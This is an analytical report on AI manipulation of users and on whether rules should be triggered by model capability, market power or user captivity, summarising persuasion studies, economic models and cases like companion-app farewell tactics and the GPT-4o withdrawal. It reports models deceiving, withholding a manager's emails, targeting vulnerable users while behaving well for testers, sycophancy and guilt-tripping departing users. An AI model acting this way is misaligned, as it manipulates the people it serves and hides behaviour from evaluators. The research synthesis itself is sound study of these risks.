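| Professional canvassers raising money for Save the Children | 14.7 pence of a £1 bonus |

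The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points. So a company or campaign with access to such a model has a more effective persuader than anyone it could hire, at least in text. This supports the premise that a model's ability affects how much harm an attempt at manipulation can do.

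However, the advantage depended on how much and how fast the AI could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Deployers choose message length and speed, so the same model can be far more persuasive in one product than in another.

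### Whether capable models are more willing to manipulate

A model can be good at manipulation and rarely attempt it. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on 15 models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, each model had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false claim. Another AI model then read the paragraph and answered a question about the claim.

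The more capable models declined this task more often. The rank correlation between capability and declining was 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

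On this test, the more capable models were less willing to deceive, but the models that refused most often seemed to be the best at deceiving when they tried. The refusals might reassure a regulator worried about ordinary use, but less so if someone can remove them, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with an open model.

Refusing an instruction also differs from behaving well without one. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 simulated scenarios. In one task, the model sold a product it knew had defects. In another, it sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on certain messages, such as billing complaints.

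The researchers ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, so a model that manipulated a lot in one task was hardly more likely to do so in another. Each correlation is imprecise because there were so few models. The rankings also came from scenarios in which the prompt permitted manipulation, and the score in one task was how far a simulated jury changed its mind, which depends partly on the model's ability.

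Circumstances often had a clearer effect than capability. Models misled buyers more when an honest answer would lose the sale. In a bargaining task, most models lied less when lying carried a penalty. Even leading models could differ greatly. In the email task, Claude almost never withheld the messages, even when the prompt permitted manipulation, while four of the other five models often withheld them.

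### Whether tendency predicts success

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often models try to manipulate people and how often they succeed. In the study's conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it did not change significantly more opinions or persuade more people to sign a petition.

The instruction sometimes made a difference in the other two subjects, finance and health. The instructed model strengthened more people's existing views on finance and reversed more people's views on health. Beliefs also changed more when the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings, but not when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

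How often a model manipulates therefore does not reliably indicate how well it persuades, so a regulator would have to measure both. Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their study cannot show whether a more capable one would manipulate more often.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Companies often train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested what models can learn from such feedback. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and rewarded models for gaining the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly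 with everyone else.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that vulnerable users and other users alike approve of 60% of honest replies. Vulnerable users, who make up 2% of users, approve of 90% of manipulative replies, and the others approve of 20%.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulates nobody | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 60.6% |

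Targeting vulnerable users gives the highest approval, though only by 0.6 points. If the model can tell who is vulnerable, training for approval favours targeting them, even though nobody told it to manipulate. The company might notice only a slight rise in user satisfaction.

This is also a problem for testing before release. If an evaluator tests the model on 50 randomly chosen users, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them is vulnerable, in which case the model would appear well behaved. Testers can reduce this risk by deliberately including vulnerable users, but they have to know which vulnerabilities to look for.

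The experiment used simulated users, who may be easier to manipulate than real people or may reward manipulation more consistently. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports a similar pattern of targeting in a different training set-up. It contrasts this with training in which the model cannot tell what kind of user it is talking to. In theory, such a model learns whatever pleases the average user, so any decline in its standards would affect everyone.

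A milder effect of training for approval is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if the people who rate answers even slightly prefer agreement, training on their ratings can amplify that preference. The paper also notes earlier findings that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. Those findings are the most direct evidence that larger models might be more prone to something close to manipulation.

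The evidence on sycophancy is disputed, however. Researchers often measure it by how many answers a model changes when the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this measure mixes up how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the initial stage mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answers. Some apparent differences in sycophancy may therefore be differences in confidence.

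How a deployer rewards a model clearly affects whether it manipulates users, whatever the effect of the model's size. A deployer can reward a model of any size for winning users' approval or keeping them on the product longer, so a rule triggered by capability would miss many products in which this kind of manipulation could develop.

### Success outside the laboratory

Most participants in these experiments were paid, and the political conversations lasted several minutes. In the contest with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would discuss tax policy with a chatbot for that long outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness does. For mass persuasion, a company's reach may therefore matter more than the quality of its model.

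The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation to Save the Children. An opinion change of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election, if a campaign could get enough voters to talk to its chatbot.

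Some products don't have to compete for attention, because people go to a shopping assistant for advice on what to buy and talk to a companion app every day. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past a conventional advertisement, block it or learn to recognise it. That is harder when the promotion is part of the assistant's answer. Single conversations also don't show what happens when someone talks to the same system hundreds of times. The effects might add up, or people might learn to ignore the tricks.

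### Would better tests repair the trigger?

A supporter of capability triggers can accept that compute is a poor proxy for a model's ability to manipulate and propose measuring that ability directly. Google already does this for its own threshold. A direct test could cover a small model that someone had made unusually persuasive and leave out a large model that was bad at persuasion.

Existing tests disagree about how models rank. Across eight of the nine tests that gave reliable results, Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the tests' rankings of 15 models. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. If a law based its threshold on one of these tests, the choice of test could determine which leading models the law covered.

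Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. The tests usually score a refusal the same as a failed attempt, so a model that refuses to play a con artist looks harmless even if it would be very good at it. When the researchers left out outright refusals and empty answers, the average correlation rose to 0.34. When they counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim in the false-claim test, its results agreed better with those of the other tests, and the more capable models ranked higher.

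A developer can measure manipulation better by testing a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less, and by reporting ability separately from willingness. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question. They also advise regulators to ask what the model had to do and how the test scored refusals. Their comparison used an AI model in place of the person being persuaded, so the results may differ with people.

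Tests on people have a further problem, because changing someone's mind and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

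With so few combinations, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a test that measured only opinions could overlook the models or strategies most likely to make someone sign a contract or send money. Results may not carry over between countries either. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, India differed significantly from the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study used more than 10,000 participants to test one model on three subjects in three countries, which Google can afford but most developers of small models can't.

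Testing a model's ability to manipulate, with its refusals removed, might be worthwhile for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse. A fraudster already intends to manipulate, so what matters most is how well the model can do it, and these tests come close to measuring that. For ordinary products, the tests would come too early. After a model passed, a deployer could start selecting its replies for time spent online or training it on user approval. The model people used would then behave differently from the one the developer tested.

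## Does market power lead firms to manipulate more, or does competition?

Economic theory supports both answers. Competition discourages manipulation when users notice it and can leave, but it can encourage manipulation that they don't notice. There is little field evidence, and much of it measures a company's popularity rather than its market power.

### The case for a market-power trigger

Supporters of tying manipulation rules to market power can argue that a dominant deployer reaches more people than a small one, holds more data about them, loses fewer of them when it treats them badly, and chooses what its system is optimised for.

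The claim about reach is the easiest to support. Affonso (2026) notes in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that 250 million customers have used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. A small change in how Rufus recommends products would affect more people than most start-ups will ever serve. But lawmakers can base a rule on the number of users without asking whether the company is dominant.

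Large platforms also collect data outside their own services. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) gives the example of people who sign in to other websites with an Alphabet or Meta account, unaware that this lets the company track them. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* argues that large platforms have not turned their data into a decisive lead over AI start-ups. But a company with no lead in building chatbots may still know more about a particular user's weaknesses. The maker of a small companion app can also learn a lot about those weaknesses from users' conversations with it. It is unclear how much the data helps, since personal information added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

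Every deployer chooses what its system is optimised for. Dominant companies differ in this respect only if they can choose with less regard for how users will react, so the case that market power leads to more manipulation depends largely on the claim that they lose fewer users.

In a hypothetical example, a company earns €10 a month from each of its 100 users. If it steered them towards products that pay it a commission, it could earn €12 from each user who stays.

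| What happens when the company starts steering | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| It does not steer | €1,000 |
| 30 users notice and leave for a rival | €840 |
| 5 users leave, because the others have nowhere better to go | €1,140 |
| Nobody notices | €1,200 |

If users notice the steering, it is profitable only for the company whose users can't easily leave. In the first section's formula, market power would then also raise the chance of a manipulation attempt. But if nobody notices, steering is profitable for both companies, and market power doesn't affect that chance.

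ICLE also doubts that many AI companies have this kind of power. Network effects seem weaker than on social media, because a user gains little when others use the same model. New companies also keep attracting investment. If this is right, a rule that applies only to dominant firms would cover few standalone chatbots, at least for now.

### When rivals correct each other

Competition might also help users by giving them more information. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that greater competition between persuaders tends to increase how much they reveal. In this kind of model, a persuader decides what evidence to produce but cannot lie about the result, and the listener draws rational conclusions.

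Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on one laptop. Users initially think there is a 30% chance that the laptop suits them, and they will buy it if the chance reaches 50%. The assistant chooses how strict a test the laptop must pass before it recommends it. With a perfect test, it would recommend the laptop only to the 30% of users it suits. It earns more from a lenient test that also passes the laptop for three in seven of the users it does not suit:

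share of users who get a recommendation = 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60%

Half of these users will be happy with the laptop, so even a user who knows how lenient the test is has just enough reason to buy. The assistant has doubled its sales without misreporting any results.

A second assistant, which earns money only when the user does not buy this laptop, could test the laptop more strictly and show half of the buyers that it does not suit them. If its evidence left some users wrongly doubtful, the first assistant could win them back with more evidence. Neither could gain anything further once every user knew the truth.

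The result depends on demanding conditions. The persuaders must start with no private information, and each must be able to produce any evidence it likes, including evidence that responds to what the others have shown. The user must be able to verify that evidence and must hear from every persuader. This last condition fails when someone consults only one assistant, because a rival can't correct what that assistant says. The persuaders' interests must also differ. Two assistants that both earn a commission on any laptop have no reason to reveal that the user's old laptop is good enough.

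Competition can also lead companies to disclose more because customers choose whom to deal with. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), companies try to win a customer by disclosing how good their own offers are. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure when there are very many. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found some support for the idea that competition increases disclosure in a laboratory experiment, where two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did alone. Those persuaders revealed their information publicly and in turn, whereas a chatbot gives its advice in private.

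A user could recreate some of this competition by asking two chatbots the same question. That would help someone choosing a laptop, but it would help much less against a companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving, because those users don't lack information.

### When a platform knows what will look good

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models how a platform might use data about its users. The platform offers products one at a time, and the user learns from experience whether each is good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem good for a while. For example, a mobile game may let new players win easily before it starts asking for money. The platform learns from data on similar users which products will be glossy for a given user.

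Suppose a good product is worth €100 to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. The user thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and will therefore pay €50 for either. Half of all bad products are glossy. If the user tries a product for a long time and nothing goes wrong, it is probably not an ordinary bad product, so it is either good (50% of all products) or glossy (25%). The chance that it is good rises to 50/75, or about 67%, and the platform can raise the price to €67.

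The platform knows that one product is glossy and therefore worthless. The other is not glossy, which gives it a 67% chance of being good. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more by recommending the worthless product, because the user keeps paying more for it without learning that it is worthless. If the gloss soon wears off, the user is sure to find out, so the platform earns more by recommending the other product, and the same data then helps the user.

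Acemoglu and colleagues also find that long-lasting gloss does more harm when the platform offers more products, provided it already has enough of them and the user has little idea which are better. This is because a larger catalogue is more likely to contain a glossy product. The finding gives some support to rules triggered by a platform's size, though the number of products is an unusual measure of size.

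The manipulation works only because the user doesn't realise how much the platform knows. A fully rational user could treat an unexpected recommendation as a warning sign, which would stop the platform from exploiting its data.

The model supports the claim about data better than the claim about market power, because it compares one platform with and without data and includes no rival platform. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, says it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate less, and that limiting platforms' size may be "too blunt a tool". A monopolist's data can also be useful to buyers. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) uses a different model and finds that a monopolist platform matches buyers with suitable products efficiently, although it also uses its information advantage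 to strengthen its bargaining position.

### Why an honest rival may not win customers

An honest company can fail to win customers by exposing a manipulative competitor, even when advertising is free. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why, using the example of a hotel that advertises a cheap room and makes its money on parking and phone calls. The argument also applies to a cheap chatbot that makes its money by steering users.

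Suppose a chatbot costs €20 a month per user to run. It steers users towards overpriced products, which costs an unaware user €8 a month, and the company receives the whole €8 in commission. An aware user avoids the steering by checking prices elsewhere, a nuisance worth €3 a month. Competition pushes the subscription price down until the company just breaks even:

subscription = €20 − (€8 × share of users who are unaware)

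An honest rival does not steer anyone and charges €20.

| Monthly cost to the user | 60% of users unaware | 25% of users unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Steering chatbot, unaware user | €15.20 + €8 = €23.20 | €18 + €8 = €26 |
| Steering chatbot, aware user | €15.20 + €3 = €18.20 | €18 + €3 = €21 |
| Honest chatbot | €20 | €20 |

When 60% of users are unaware, the honest company could run a campaign explaining the steering. The users who understood it would keep the steering chatbot and start checking prices, because that costs them €18.20 instead of €20. The campaign would help those users and hurt the steering company, but the honest company would gain no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Aware users have a reason to stay because unaware users subsidize their low price.

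When only 25% of users are unaware of the steering, the subsidy is too small, so aware users prefer the honest chatbot. The threshold is the cost of avoiding the steering divided by what an unaware user loses to it, which here is 3/8, or 37.5%. Users may learn from experience, which would push the unaware share below this threshold, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that new customers, forgetfulness and new tricks can push it back up.

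In the basic version of this model, market power raises the subscription price but doesn't affect whether companies hide the steering. A dominance trigger would then miss the problem. However, Gabaix and Laibson add that if educating consumers is expensive, companies hide more in less competitive markets, which is an argument for the trigger.

The curse is also weaker when manipulation hurts users much more than it benefits the company. Suppose the steering still costs unaware users €8 but earns the company only €2. With 60% of users unaware, the subscription would be €18.80, and an aware user would pay €21.80 in total, more than the honest rival charges. Honest competitors may do better against a companion app whose pleas keep users awake but bring in little money, as long as users recognise what the app is doing.

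### When the chatbot is free

Many chatbots have no subscription price to cut. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets in which companies cannot lower the visible price any further. Unlike in the previous example, customers who use the product cannot avoid the hidden charge. Competition no longer returns the profits from that charge to customers as discounts, so each company has more to lose by exposing it.

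Suppose several companies offer the same free chatbot. It costs €1 a month per user to run and brings in €5 through hidden steering, a profit of €4. If one company exposed the steering, every user would understand it, and none would pay more than €2 in total for a chatbot. The company that exposed it could win the whole market, but would earn at most €1 per user. Exposure therefore pays only if:

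market share × €4 < €1

A company gains from exposing the steering only if it has less than 25% of the market. Four equal companies would therefore have no reason to expose it, whereas any one of five equal companies would.

This is the clearest theoretical link between market share and deception, but it does not fit well with rules triggered by a company's dominance. Only one company needs to expose the steering, so the smallest company matters most. If a dominant company had 80% of the market and a small rival had 20%, the rival would expose the steering, and users would be better off than with four equal companies. In practice, the rival might struggle to reach the dominant company's users or persuade them to switch. Heidhues and colleagues find that deception is more likely to last if exposing it costs money or reaches only some consumers.

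More competitors do not help at all if the product is worth less to an informed user than it costs to provide. If users would pay only €0.50 for the chatbot once they understood it, no company could profit from explaining it to them. For the same reason, a good product can help a bad one survive. People who understand the market choose the good product, so the bad one is left with customers who do not understand the market, and no seller of the bad product can profit by explaining what is wrong with it.

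Making products easier to compare can backfire too. *Deception and Competition in Search Markets* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2018) models a market where some buyers overlook hidden flaws. As searching becomes easier in this model, flawed products eventually drive out better ones. Firms can also make comparison harder. In a market experiment by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), competing firms kept presenting similar products in different ways, which let them keep prices high.

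### The claim that competition forces firms to manipulate

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, argue in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that some company will exploit any human weakness it can profit from, and that its competitors will have to follow. They call the result a "phishing equilibrium". Shiller told ProMarket that the problem is worst where competition keeps profit margins narrow: "You as a business cannot not do these tricks."

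A start-up with a companion app might face this pressure. If competitors use guilt trips to keep users talking and sell more subscriptions as a result, they can spend more on advertising and better models. A start-up that stays honest may run out of money before users notice the difference. A dominant company with large profits could afford to be honest, although nothing would force it to be.

In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof gave the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. As the financial industry became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business. Investors still relied on the ratings, and the agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities.

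The agencies competed for business from companies that wanted high ratings, while investors bore the losses. Chatbots could develop a similar conflict if advertisers or sellers pay for recommendations. If users pay the full cost and can judge the advice, competition is more likely to favour honesty. The ratings example shows that competition can make advice worse when the people relying on it aren't the ones paying for it, but not that competition makes firms manipulate in general.

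Akerlof and Shiller mostly argue from cases like this one, which cannot show whether competitive markets have more manipulation than concentrated ones. When ProMarket asked whether large firms manipulate more, Shiller said the idea sounded plausible but that he had not researched it. He thought size mattered most for mass advertising, and perhaps less now that companies can target their messages.

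### Dark patterns on popular shopping sites

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) measured how common manipulative design was on English-language shopping websites. The researchers' software visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 sites, put products in the basket and tried to reach the checkout. The researchers then looked for dark patterns in the text it had collected.

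"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11.1% of the sites checked. The most common were warnings of low stock (632 cases) and countdown timers (393). Another 169 were messages meant to shame users out of a choice, much like those some companion apps send when people say goodbye. The true numbers were probably higher, because the software checked only the text of a few pages per site.

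More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns. The correlation between dark pattern use and popularity rank was −0.62, where rank 1 is the most visited site. Only one site in nine had dark patterns, so a correlation this strong must describe groups of similarly ranked sites, not individual sites. Popularity is therefore a much weaker predictor of whether a particular site uses them.

Popularity is also a poor measure of market power. A busy shoe shop may have dozens of competitors that customers can reach in seconds, so the result fits Akerlof and Shiller's argument as well as it fits the case for a market-power trigger. The correlation doesn't show that popularity causes manipulation, either. Popular sites may have more staff to test which designs sell, or the dark patterns may have helped them become popular. A study that followed the same sites before and after a merger or the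 arrival of a strong competitor would provide better evidence.

Small shops did not need much expertise to use dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied them ready-made, and two openly advertised features for showing deceptive messages. AI companies can spread manipulative techniques in a similar way by selling a model or a set of instructions to many small deployers.

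Comparisons of chatbots don't settle the question either. The companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study differed in how often they manipulated users, and the app that did so most often was still popular. This suggests that competition neither forces every company to manipulate nor reliably punishes manipulation, but the researchers did not measure the apps' market power. Leading models also differed greatly in Zaman and colleagues' tests, so some of the variation between products may come from how developers train their models and have little to do with market conditions.

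### A simulated market for AI shopping agents

Affonso's simulation shows how a platform and its sellers could exploit shoppers without agreeing to do so. It contains one platform, six sellers and an AI agent that chooses products for shoppers. The agent is a formula rather than a language model, but Affonso set its biases to match those found in tests of real models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time.

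The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' payments. It can also add badges such as "Best Seller", or decoys that make another product look better. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent. In each run, the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds which choices earn them the most. Affonso measures the effect on consumers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

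| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Persuasion by sellers alone did no harm because the platform still ranked products by quality. Sellers of better products earned higher margins and could spend more on persuasive descriptions, so the agent chose good products more often. When the platform ranked products by payment instead, sellers of poor products could buy the top positions and use the same persuasive methods there.

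Affonso also fixed the ranking rule in advance and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' tactics made consumers 7% to 9% better off when payments carried up to two-thirds of the weight in the ranking, but 69.2% worse off when payments alone decided it. Requiring platforms to give quality some weight might prevent most of the harm in this market, whatever the platform's size.

More competition between sellers did not reliably protect consumers. When the platform and sellers both learned, consumers lost 17.3% with four sellers, 37.1% with six and 20.4% with 36. Human checks helped more consistently, but consumers still lost 15.1% even when they overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

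The harm also depended on the agent's biases. When the agent judged products only on quality and price, the extra harm from combining the platform's and sellers' tactics fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Affonso based the biases partly on tests of models from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit. The tactics target the agent rather than the shopper, so a law that defines manipulation as impairing a person's judgement might not cover them, even though the shopper is harmed.

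Affonso calls the platform a gatekeeper because it controls the ranking, not because of its market share. A small shopping assistant that ranked products only by payment could harm each of its users as much as a large one. The simulation has only one platform, so it does not test whether competition between platforms would help users. A second platform that ranked by quality would win customers only if they could see that its recommendations were better, and people who let an agent choose for them may never look at the alternatives.

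## Is captivity a better trigger than market share?

A company can have a small share of the market and still have users who find it very hard to leave. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users of Replika, a companion app with about 2.5 million active users, compared with 28 million for its rival Character.AI. They felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. They were volunteers from Reddit communities about Replika, so the result describes devoted users rather than typical ones.

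A simple comparison shows how a user becomes captive. Suppose that over the next year a service is worth €100 to someone, the best alternative is worth €140, and switching would cost them €60 in time, money and distress. They stay, because:

value of current service + cost of switching > value of alternative

The company could make its service up to €20 worse before this person left. Its market share doesn't appear in the comparison.

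### What makes a chatbot hard to leave

Switching chatbots is difficult partly for practical reasons. A chatbot that has stored years of conversations has information about a user's projects and preferences that a rival would have to gather from scratch. A business may also have connected the chatbot to its files and software. Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, distinguishes what a service learns across its users from what it learns about each one. Learning across users favours large companies, but even a tiny company can learn a great deal about one loyal customer.

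Contracts can also keep people with a product. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues list Replika's prices as $19.99 for a month and $299.99 for a lifetime. Someone who has bought the lifetime plan can stay at no extra cost but would have to pay again elsewhere. Employees may have no choice if their employer picks the product. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, one person complained in a post of being "stuck on a teams account" without it (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

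Captivity can also be emotional, because leaving an AI companion may feel like losing a friend or partner. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising gives AI companies a reason to foster emotional dependence, partly because it makes switching harder. If so, captivity may result from manipulation, and a rule that applied only once users were captive would come too late to prevent it.

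### Kodak and its locked-in customers

In antitrust cases, courts usually ask whether a company has power over a whole market. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court accepted that a company might instead have power over its existing customers.

Kodak competed with other makers of photocopiers and microfilm equipment. Independent companies repaired Kodak machines for much less than Kodak charged. In 1985 and 1986, Kodak began selling spare parts only to owners who used Kodak's repair service or did their own repairs. Many of the independents went out of business, and 18 of them sued.

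Kodak argued that it could not overcharge for repairs because buyers would then choose another maker's machines. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives two reasons to doubt this. Buyers could not easily work out a machine's lifetime cost in advance. Existing owners had also spent a lot on equipment with little resale value, so they would accept some price increases before changing brands. Overcharging them could be profitable if switching costs were high compared with the increase and Kodak had many existing customers compared with new ones. It would be even more profitable if Kodak could offer new customers a better deal.

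Much of this reasoning fits companion apps. A new user cannot know how the app will behave in two years, because the company can change the model at any time. The app can also easily treat people differently, since the model writes each reply separately. It could be undemanding with newcomers and put pressure on those who have grown attached.

However, the Court decided only that the case should go to trial, and said Kodak's arguments might still prove correct. A jury later found against Kodak, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the verdict in 1997. The dissenting justices had warned of a torrent of litigation, according to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012). Lower courts have since interpreted the Supreme Court's ruling narrowly, and several have rejected claims by customers who knew about the restriction when they bought the product.

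In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court set out what a plaintiff must show to treat one brand's customers as a separate market. Customers must generally have been unaware of the restriction when they bought the product, information costs must have kept them from estimating the product's lifetime cost, and switching must be costly. The court said switching costs need not be monetary, so a plaintiff could argue that emotional ones count. But a chatbot company could weaken such a claim by telling customers at the start what it might change later.

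A more basic problem is that proving customers are captive establishes only part of an antitrust case. Kodak's customers were captive, but the alleged wrong was driving out rival repairers. A companion app that pleads with attached users may not exclude any competitor, even if those users are captive.

### Undue influence over a consumer

EU consumer law fits the problem better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which it defines as exploiting "a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the person's ability to make an informed decision. A company can have this kind of power without having market power. A small lender, for instance, could exert undue influence by giving a struggling borrower more time to pay only if they bought another of its products.

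Under the directive, an authority judging whether a practice is aggressive should consider, among other things, its timing and persistence, whether the trader knowingly exploits a serious misfortune, and whether the trader puts onerous barriers in the way of someone who wants to end a contract or switch to a competitor. A chatbot that pleads with a recently bereaved user who is trying to cancel a subscription could meet all of these criteria.

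Captivity alone would not be illegal. In a 2019 case about the Polish phone company Orange Polska, the EU Court of Justice said that undue influence requires active pressure that forces the consumer's will. The practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Buying a subscription is clearly such a decision, and the European Commission said in 2021 guidance, which does not bind courts, that continuing to use a service can be one too. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat a user's affection for a chatbot as a position of power.

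The pressure requirement could exclude some effective tactics. "Please don't leave, I need you" puts pressure on the user, but "before you go, I want to say one more thing" hardly does. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the second message kept people talking longer.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish. Long conversations were more likely to include a farewell. A company can therefore often tell when an engaged user is about to leave.

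The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps, after only four exchanges. Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 57% on Talkie, slightly lower than on PolyBuzz, and 26.5% on Character.AI. None of Flourish's replies were manipulative. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no paid extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people online.

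In the main experiment, people talked to the researchers' chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. A separate group of 1,137 people read similar exchanges from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclination to quit the app |
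|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Another 3.2% of manipulative replies ignored the farewell, a tactic the researchers did not test. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

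The hint was the most effective reply, and it did not make people significantly more inclined to quit. People who notice manipulation can defend themselves to some extent. In a 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues report that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived manipulative intent. But if users punish companies only for manipulation they notice, companies would still benefit from using the hint.

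These results weaken the case for a captivity trigger, because the participants had no history with the chatbot and nothing to lose by leaving. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Longer relationships might still strengthen some tactics, particularly those that rely on guilt, but none of the experiments tested this.

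The most intimate apps weren't the most manipulative either. Replika, which offers a single, emotionally supportive companion, used manipulative replies about half as often as PolyBuzz and Talkie, where people can choose among many characters. Six apps are too few to establish a pattern. But the researchers note that many companion apps lose a large share of their users over time. Some companies may therefore plead with users because users leave so easily, and a captivity trigger would miss those companies.

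### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some of the best evidence of attachment comes from ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general assistant. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but users protested and it brought GPT-4o back within days. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest, which used the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

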